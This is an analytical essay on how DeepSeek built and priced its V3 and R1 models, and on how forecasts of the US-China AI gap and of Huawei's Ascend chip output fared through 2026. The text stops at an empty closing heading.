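DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Toner, Xiao and Ding had already argued that Chinese developers depended on foreign research and chips, while Triolo, Schaefer and Omaar had argued that China was catching up. DeepSeek described both models in unusually detailed papers, so outsiders can check these arguments against how the company built the models as well as how the models scored.

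### How DeepSeek built V3

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 is a "mixture of experts", in which most parameters belong to small networks called experts, and only a few experts process each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion per token. In most layers, a router scores 256 experts on how well they suit the token and sends it to the best eight. One additional expert processes every token.

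Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a small correction to each expert's score, used only when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the correction goes down for overloaded experts and up for underused ones.

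DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 designed to stay within the export controls of October 2022. The H800 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the H100's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. This is a serious handicap for a mixture of experts, because tokens have to travel between experts on different chips. By Epoch's rough calculation, the traffic alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of the main training run. DeepSeek's engineers ran most of the transfers at the same time as calculations, and arranged for experts on nearby chips to work together more often. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which saves time and memory but causes larger rounding errors. They say nobody had previously shown that this worked for such a large model.

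### What the $5.6 million covers

V3's main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 to train the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final stage, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that its training cost estimate leaves out earlier research and test runs. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang wrote in a guest post for ChinaTalk in late January 2025 that it also leaves out staff, data and infrastructure. They noted that DeepSeek had operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and reportedly had 50,000 H800s. DeepSeek probably needed far more hardware to find out how to train V3 cheaply than to train it.

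Many Americans suspected that DeepSeek had lied about the cost of training V3, but Epoch AI found no evidence of this. Epoch estimated that V3 required so little computation that the chips must have been running at only about 23% of their full speed, which made the reported cost surprisingly high. The figure is therefore credible as the price of one training run, but it isn't comparable to an American company's whole research budget.

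Training R1 added little to the cost, because DeepSeek built it from V3. Epoch AI guessed about $1 million. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek disclosed the actual figure, $294,000, when Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025. Epoch had guessed how many answers the model generated in each training step, and the revised paper gave a much lower number.

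### A sixth of GPT-4's compute

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. V3 read 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ training operations for V3 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, about six times as many. Yet V3 scored 136.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly 11 points more than GPT-4. Epoch gives one score for V3's December version and its March 2025 update, so the original may have been somewhat weaker. Most of the reduction in computation came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, the same training would have taken 18 times as many operations, or almost three times as many as GPT-4.

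Part of this was ordinary progress. A sixfold saving over the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and V3 is slightly less than threefold a year, about the rate researchers had measured for 2012 to 2023. But V3 was much better than GPT-4, so the saving for equal capability was larger. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, estimated that the compute needed to reach a level of capability someone else had already reached fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

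Alibaba had achieved a similar result before DeepSeek. Epoch's table shows that its Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored within half a point of GPT-4 with a seventh of the training compute. Anyone who followed such figures had evidence six months before V3 that a Chinese company could nearly match a leading American model with much less compute.

The comparison with V3's contemporaries is more surprising. Willison noted when V3 appeared that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest American open-weight model, had taken 11 times as many chip-hours to train. Llama scored almost nine points lower than V3 on the ECI. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, over 100 times as many as V3. GPT-4.5 scored less than one point higher than V3, which Epoch treats as a tie. An analyst who knew only how much compute each country had would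 have expected a far larger American lead.

### How R1 learned to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI showed with o1-preview that a model does much better on hard problems if it learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The company began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. It gave V3's base model mathematics, coding and logic problems with answers that a computer could check, and had it attempt each problem 16 times. An attempt earned a reward r for a correct answer in the right format. DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

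A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. Suppose four of 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The method is a kind of reinforcement learning, and it needs no human examples of good reasoning. Unlike the standard method, it also doesn't need a second large model to estimate how promising an answer is.

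R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model began to check its own work and try other approaches without being shown how. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3's base model on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 worked solutions, returned to the base model and trained it on these and 200,000 other examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

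R1 was about as good as o1 on the tests DeepSeek chose. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks with scores for both models, and o1 scored higher on six. DeepSeek acknowledged in its R1 paper that the model could not use tools such as search engines and was not much better than V3 at software engineering.

### The reaction in January 2025

A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy. But V3's cost had been public for a month, and DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November. Millions of people could try the finished model only in January, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

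DeepSeek also charged developers much less for R1 than OpenAI charged for o1, the equivalent American model: $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's profit margin, so the price gap exaggerated DeepSeek's technical advantage.

Heim and Huang gave a good reason not to conclude that chips had stopped mattering. More efficient training lets a company with few chips build models it previously couldn't, but a company with many chips can use the same methods to build better ones. DeepSeek had published its methods, so American companies could adopt them.

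### What the two models settled

The people who had said the gap was closing were right. When R1 came out, it was one to four months behind on the ECI, which fulfilled Triolo and Schaefer's forecast and left no case for saying the gap was "years, not months". But a single release can't show that a gap will keep closing, and this one grew again during 2025.

The claim that Chinese work was entirely derivative fared worse than the claim that it was partly derivative. DeepSeek couldn't have reproduced o1 from a published method, because none existed. It had introduced its version of reinforcement learning and V3's memory-saving attention mechanism in its own earlier papers. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have been influenced by R1. Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at CSIS,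 a Washington think tank, wrote that some of DeepSeek's innovations were "genuinely new" and that Americans had discovered others independently.

The evidence still supported the weaker claim, that China was a fast follower. OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1-preview, first, and knowing that something can be done prevents much failed research. Geopolitechs' *Does China's DeepSeek-V3 make the computing power advantages of US AI companies less important?* made this argument about V3, writing that DeepSeek had worked "with the answers already in hand". R1 is better evidence for the argument than V3 because it came only four months after o1-preview.

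R1 showed that the chip controls had not yet put near-frontier models out of China's reach. Many people read more into it, but it couldn't show whether the controls would do so later. DeepSeek did most of the training on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Heim and Huang wrote that, for DeepSeek's purposes, the H800 performed much like the H100. Companies keep AI chips for years, so a model from January 2025 mostly reflected what its developer had been able to buy before the rules became strict.

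R1 also did not contradict Ding's December 2024 view that chip restrictions were slowing Chinese AI down, because a company can catch up with a rival even if it would have moved faster with more chips.

### Forecasts made after R1

Forecasters in early 2025 knew what DeepSeek had achieved, so their forecasts are a second round and a fairer test of whether they could judge the trend.

On 7 March 2025 Allen wrote that, however strict the export controls, it was "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two" (reported in Lim 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.*). He was right, as the longest lag on the ECI since then was about nine months, in January 2026. His forecast was also cautious, since a lag of 18 months would not have contradicted it. A forecaster who simply assumed that the lag would not exceed the 14 months between GPT-4 and the first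 Chinese model to surpass it would have done slightly better.

Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats, was more precise. On 8 May 2025 it put Chinese models three to six months behind. It based this on ratings like Arena's, but the ECI supports it too, since no Chinese model had by then passed o1, which was almost five months old.

Recorded Future added that the lag was shortening, and for a while it was. When Alibaba's Qwen3 passed o1 in late July 2025, the oldest American model still ahead was o3, which was just over three months old. The lag then grew until January 2026 and shortened again afterwards, but the estimate for Kimi K3 in July 2026 was still four to five months, about the same as when Recorded Future published its report. More broadly, Recorded Future forecast that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030, though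 Chinese models might sometimes do better in particular areas. Kimi K3 later did so in front-end coding, where it ranked first in Arena's tests.

It was harder to say whether other Chinese start-ups could repeat DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek was unusual because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also started an investment firm that trades by algorithm. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: the view from China* includes a comment that trading was, in a sense, DeepSeek's business model, and that making money from AI was not a high priority. Start-ups that depended on outside investors could not easily copy that approach.

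The doubt about other start-ups was wrong, since by late 2026 Moonshot AI had overtaken DeepSeek as the maker of the strongest Chinese model. Moonshot had already repeated DeepSeek's efficiency in November 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of its K2 model. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1. The model scored 145.1 on the ECI, nearly six points above R1 and level with DeepSeek's V3.2 from the following month. But the frontier had moved by then, and Moonshot did not get as close to it as DeepSeek had. Kimi K2 Thinking appeared almost seven months after o3, the first American model to score higher, whereas R1 had appeared 34 days after o1.

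The forecast that chip limits would bite later, for which Heim and Huang gave no date, is the hardest to score. They wrote that the controls "haven't yet had time to bite" and that the test would come when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres. If the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips for training, they expected the controls to significantly affect China's frontier models. They also expected the controls to limit how many users Chinese companies could serve and how much training data they could generate with their own models.

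Training compute in 2025 fits their forecast well. By Epoch's estimates, Chinese companies trained most of their leading models that year with 3.6 to 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, hardly more than V3 needed in 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, still less than GPT-4 took. The estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 are 6.6 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶, though both are speculative. Chinese companies also had smaller budgets, so chips may not be the only reason they used less compute.

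The record on capability fits Heim and Huang's view less well. If chips had become a binding limit in 2025, the lag should have kept growing as American companies built larger data centres. It did grow until January 2026, but by December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Heim and Huang were therefore partly right. The chip shortage held down the size of Chinese training runs for at least a year, but by the end of 2026 it had not produced a lasting increase in the lag. One possible reason is that Chinese companies found a substitute for compute.

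### The distillation dispute

In January 2025, media reports suggested that people at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The American government made a much broader accusation in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They said the companies hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had taken.

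The evidence in the advisory is weaker for R1 than for later models. It names 12 American models from which DeepSeek allegedly distilled data for R1 and V3. According to Epoch AI's table of release dates, at least eight of them came out after R1, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The advisory also dates the activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, another of the 12, came out on 29 September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but distillation for those versions can't explain R1's score in January. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available in time, but neither was a reasoning model, and the list doesn't include o1.

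DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the revised R1 paper, they write that they trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those indirectly. DeepSeek hasn't published the data, so outsiders can't check this. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the method worked well enough without them.

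In talks with the United States in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs.

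The billions of tokens that DeepSeek allegedly distilled can't have replaced V3's main training run, which used 14.8 trillion, but they would be enough to matter a great deal in the later stages of training. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 came to about 6.4 billion tokens. That was enough to turn a base model into a good reasoner, and Epoch thinks this is why companies such as OpenAI keep their models' full reasoning secret.

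Even so, the 2023 forecast of "years, not months" was wrong. The first Chinese model passed GPT-4 on the ECI in May 2024, before the earliest date in the agencies' account. Forecasts of how far behind Chinese models will be are also about capability, and a model developed partly by copying is just as capable. Forecasters could have allowed for distillation, which DeepSeek itself used openly to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models.

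Copying does matter when judging the reasons behind a forecast. If the agencies are right, Toner, Xiao and Ding's argument that dependence on foreign work would keep Chinese companies from leading is stronger than R1 made it look. Nobody can distil a public model before its release. The agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, so the data could have influenced only the last few weeks of training.

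Heim and Huang's forecast would also look better, because Chinese companies that save compute by using American models' answers may be hurt more by the chip controls than their models' scores suggest. The agencies have asked American companies to detect such use and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If the American companies succeed and the lag then grows well beyond its 2026 range of three to eight months, distillation was probably a main cause of the catch-up. It probably wasn't if the lag stays within that range.

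### Verdicts on the second round

| Claim | Date | Type | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls will have a larger effect later (Heim and Huang) | January 2025 | Trend | Partly right: training runs stayed small in 2025, but the lag did not grow lastingly |
| A US lead of more than a year or two is unrealistic (Allen) | March 2025 | Trend | Right, but cautious |
| Other Chinese start-ups may be unable to repeat DeepSeek's success (a doubt after R1) | Early 2025 | Ceiling | Wrong |
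| Chinese models are three to six months behind (Recorded Future) | May 2025 | Level | Right |
| The lag is shortening (Recorded Future) | May 2025 | Trend | Partly right: it shortened until July, then grew until January 2026 |
| Chinese models may do better at times or in some areas (Recorded Future) | May 2025 | Trend | Right |
| China is unlikely to overtake the US lastingly by 2030 (Recorded Future) | May 2025 | Trend | Open, right so far |

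## Huawei's Ascend chips against the forecasts

Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang expected the export controls to hurt China most once its companies had to replace or add to the Nvidia chips they already owned. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese replacement, so a forecast of Ascend output also predicts how much the controls will hurt. Analysts usually gave numbers for chips, whereas many had offered only phrases such as "years, not months" for models. But they often counted different things, and the highest forecast for 2025 was four times the lowest.

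### What limits production

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data and deliver it fast enough to keep the logic dies working. Both sit on an interposer, a base layer full of tiny wires. A shortage of any of these parts limits the number of finished chips.

Huawei designs its logic dies and has had them made by TSMC in Taiwan, the world's most advanced contract chipmaker, and SMIC, China's leading one. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), says that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. Huawei relied on this stockpile in 2024 and 2025 while SMIC expanded. SMIC can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best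 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

Some dies have defects and don't work. The share that do is called the yield. If defects are spread randomly, with D defects per unit of area, a die of area A has none with probability

e^(−AD)

so the yield drops quickly as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip with an area of 137 mm² and a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 910C, its best chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. More small dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get over three times as many working dies from each one. Epoch thinks this is why Huawei made the dies smaller, although a smaller die does less work.

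Most of Huawei's HBM came from South Korea. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung sent seven million stacks to China in between. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in total. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had shipped little HBM of its own by then.

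The last step is packaging, which joins the dies and memory on the interposer. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of Huawei's packages fail at this step, wasting good dies and scarce memory.

### Dies, chips and H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, of which 600,000 were 910Cs and 200,000 were the older 910B. A 910C has two logic dies and a 910B has one, so the finished chips contained 1.4 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei used 1.75 million dies.

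Neither number shows how much computing power Huawei added. For that, analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents:

number of chips × (operations per second of the chip ÷ operations per second of Nvidia's H100)

Epoch estimates that Huawei produced 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. Huawei's output that year was therefore 1.75 million, 800,000 or 530,000, depending on the unit. Dies give the highest count and H100-equivalents the lowest, so someone can make Huawei look strong or weak by choosing the unit.

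Measuring in H100-equivalents still somewhat overstates Huawei's computing power, because the conversion relies on the speeds that companies list for their chips. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so an Ascend chip probably spends more of its time waiting for data than an Nvidia chip does.

A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. However many chips Huawei shipped in 2025, far fewer than 800,000 had only Chinese dies and Chinese HBM.

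### The forecasts for 2025

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, testified at a hearing on "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2025). He said Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he was responding to lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground. A low number suited Kessler because he ran the controls, but he also warned against a "false sense of security" and said China was "catching up quickly".

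Other forecasts were much higher. Bloomberg reported that Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues projected 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues had an advantage over Kessler because two-thirds of the year had already passed.

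| Source | What it counted | Number for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | Ascend production capacity | At or below 200,000 |
| Huawei's plan, reported by Bloomberg | 910C only | About 300,000 |
| Bernstein | 910B and 910C | 700,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 910B and 910C, with dies from TSMC and SMIC | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI, looking back | 910B and 910C | About 800,000 |
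| IDC, looking back | Huawei AI chips shipped in China | About 812,000 |

Epoch's figure almost exactly matches SemiAnalysis's projection, but the two aren't independent. Epoch says it built its Huawei estimates from those of outside analysts, and for the 910C it used SemiAnalysis's number because SemiAnalysis had published the most detail. Any error in SemiAnalysis's number would probably have led to an error of about the same size in Epoch's.

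The market research firm IDC provides a better check. Its report put Huawei's shipments in China at about 812,000 chips, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. IDC may have some of the same industry contacts as SemiAnalysis, but it counted chips delivered to customers, while SemiAnalysis worked forward from supplies of dies and memory. The two methods could easily have given different answers.

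Kessler's forecast was therefore too low by a factor of four. Epoch suggests that he may have meant only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain. He didn't say so, and it would be an odd way to measure what Huawei could deliver to Chinese AI companies. The number may not match SMIC's share of production either. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though they thought a lack of HBM would leave many of them unused. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

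Huawei's reported production plan for the 910C was also too low. Epoch estimates that Huawei made about 600,000 of the chips in 2025, the number it had reportedly planned to make in 2026.

### The forecasts for 2026

Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to produce about two million stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and concluded that Chinese output would fall if nobody smuggled memory. They dismissed slower, more common memory, such as the LPDDR used in phones, as unsuitable for leading language models.

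Huawei made two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB of a slower kind that Epoch thinks is close to LPDDR. Its bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C. The 950DT uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and reaches four terabytes per second.

The split makes sense because a language model answers in two stages. In the prefill stage, it processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. In the decode stage, it writes the answer one token at a time and rereads its parameters from memory at each step, so slow memory limits decoding much more. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

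Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of the total is therefore the chip with the kind of memory SemiAnalysis had dismissed. Smuggling doesn't explain the error in its forecast either. Epoch thinks smuggled memory accounts for 150,000 of the 910Cs and 80,000 of the 950DTs, and without those chips the total would still be 1.27 million.

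SemiAnalysis did much better on the supply of Chinese HBM, the obstacle it was most worried about. Epoch estimates that there will be enough for 240,000 chips, just below SemiAnalysis's range, though the agreement is again partly circular because Epoch took its figures for CXMT's HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis. The forecast went wrong because SemiAnalysis treated a shortage of HBM as a shortage of usable memory.

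Epoch notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips. The match isn't strong confirmation, because Epoch's figure for the 950PR comes from a Tom's Hardware report on Huawei's plans. Both totals could be too high if Huawei misses its targets.

The first count of actual shipments is below Epoch's pace. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China between January and June 2026, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). It would have to ship 928,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million for the year. Some increase is likely because the 950DT was due only in the fourth quarter, but this would be a steep rise of 62% over the first half. Shipments also differ from production, since a chip made in December may reach its buyer in January.

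The same count weighs against the forecast of under a million, which would require Huawei to ship fewer than 428,000 chips in the second half, a drop of a quarter from the first half. Weak demand won't cause such a drop. 快科技's *华为中国份额反超英伟达* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 30 November, reports a statement by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, that the company couldn't make enough chips to meet demand even within China.

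The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 disagree more. Morgan Stanley expects better supplies of advanced logic and Chinese HBM to raise output to 4.8 million Chinese AI chips in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). Epoch expects Huawei's output using Chinese HBM to reach only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. Morgan Stanley counts chips of any strength from every Chinese company, but if those chips averaged half an H100, they would total 2.4 million H100-equivalents a year earlier. Both forecasts can be right only if other companies make a large share of the chips, most of the chips are weak, or many use memory that Epoch leaves out of its baseline.

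### Huawei beside Nvidia

Epoch converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 into 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is then

0.88 ÷ 23 ≈ 3.8%

of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about 3.9 times as many chips, and its average chip is about 6.6 times as powerful, so its total is about 26 times as large. Even at the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share only reaches 6%.

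The number of Huawei chips rises by almost 90% from 2025 to 2026, but their computing power in this unit rises by only about two-thirds. Epoch counts a 910C as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as only about 0.5, because Huawei used less die area in the 950 to get more working chips. The 950 has other advantages, including support for lower-precision arithmetic that the 910C can't do and for programs written in the style of Nvidia's.

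Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM and made only chips that use HBM, Nvidia would lead it nearly 200-fold in total computing power. Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 as CXMT expands, while the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to ninefold. Nvidia would then lead by about 100-fold, and Huawei's main problem would have shifted from memory supply to the quality of its logic dies.

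Ascend chips compare better on memory. In 2026 they deliver about as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Nvidia's chips, which matters for decoding. Epoch guesses that a 950DT will cost about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. At that price, the 950DT would provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, but less than a third of the arithmetic throughput per dollar.

The 4% figure is a good measure of Huawei as a manufacturer but a much weaker measure of how far Chinese AI companies are behind American ones, because no single American rival gets most of Nvidia's output and Chinese companies also buy or rent Nvidia chips.

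### Huawei's published schedule

Huawei published its own forecasts in September 2025. Xu explained in the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* how the company would build large computers from many weaker chips. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reported the schedule Huawei announced at the same event: the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in the fourth, the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027 and the 970 at the end of 2028.

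Huawei met the first of these dates. Epoch found that the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* that Huawei also launched the Atlas 350 accelerator that spring. Huawei claimed it had nearly three times the performance of Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had weakened the H20 for the Chinese market to about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so three times the H20's speed is still less than half the H100's, which agrees with Epoch's estimate for the 950.

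Huawei's April 2026 slide deck still had the original dates (Huawei, 2026). On 17 September, another rotating chairman, David Wang, announced that the 960 would also come in two versions. The 960DT, for decoding and training, would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT would therefore arrive three quarters earlier than planned. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, called the announcement more interesting than a chip launch but noted that Huawei had admitted supply couldn't keep up with demand.

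The new schedule is evidence against the view that the controls would delay Huawei's designs, but it is weaker evidence about how many chips Huawei can make. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Epoch thinks the 950DTs of 2026 have 96 GB each, so one 960DT uses as much memory as three of them. Huawei's roadmap only doubles performance from one generation to the next. If HBM remains the bottleneck, switching to the new chip early could leave Huawei with less total computing power than before, though memory bandwidth per chip would more than double.

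Huawei also plans a suspiciously short gap of about one quarter between the 950DT and its successor. Either Huawei will make the 950DT only briefly, or "launch" means something well short of mass production. The 950DT can't be scored until fourth-quarter shipments are known, and the 960 is still only planned.

Epoch forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's in quality until at least 2030. The 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so the forecast starts from a lag of about four years. The 970, due in late 2028, would be the first Ascend to approach the speed of Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. Huawei changed its schedule after Epoch made this forecast, but the change affects the 960, not the 970. For a breakthrough, Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies. It plans to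 use LogicFolding in phone chips from 2026 but not in an Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser dies.

Huawei has responded by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in one of Nvidia's racks, and its next system is meant to join 8,192. Wang said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 such "supernodes" to over 370 customers, but didn't say how many chips they contained. Xu has claimed that Huawei leads the world in these systems. Epoch agrees that they are Huawei's strongest area, but points out that chips at opposite ends of the largest system share slower connections. Huawei doesn't publish measurements of how much this slows the system, so outsiders can't test Xu's claim.

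### Running models and training them

Many analysts expected Ascend chips to be more useful for running finished models (inference) than for training new ones. Training needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks, and a single weak link or software fault can stop all of them. Inference tolerates faults better because each group of chips can serve its own users.

The best-known test of Huawei's Ascend chips supports the skeptical forecasts. Epoch recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascends, couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also blamed Huawei's chips for delaying DeepSeek's next model. They added that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware in September 2025.

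Huawei designed half of its expected 2026 chip output for the prefill stage of inference. Asia Society reported that the leading Chinese developers still trained mostly on Nvidia-class hardware. The expectation was correct through 2026.

The usual view of Huawei's chips may not stay right. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, said software had been a huge barrier for Ascend two years earlier but that the gap with Nvidia had narrowed greatly. He has an interest in saying so. DeepSeek's release of open-source software for Ascend at the end of September 2026, reported by 东方财富网, is a better sign. Liao also said that Huawei was testing a system of 256,000 accelerator cards, according to 快科技's *华为：昇腾AI芯片中国份额已超过英伟达* (2026). He expected six or seven Chinese labs to use such systems over the next two years to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters. Even a 10-trillion-parameter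 model would be more than three times the size of Kimi K3. If one of those labs trains a leading model entirely on Ascends by late 2028, the usual view will need to change.

### Does Huawei outsell Nvidia in China?

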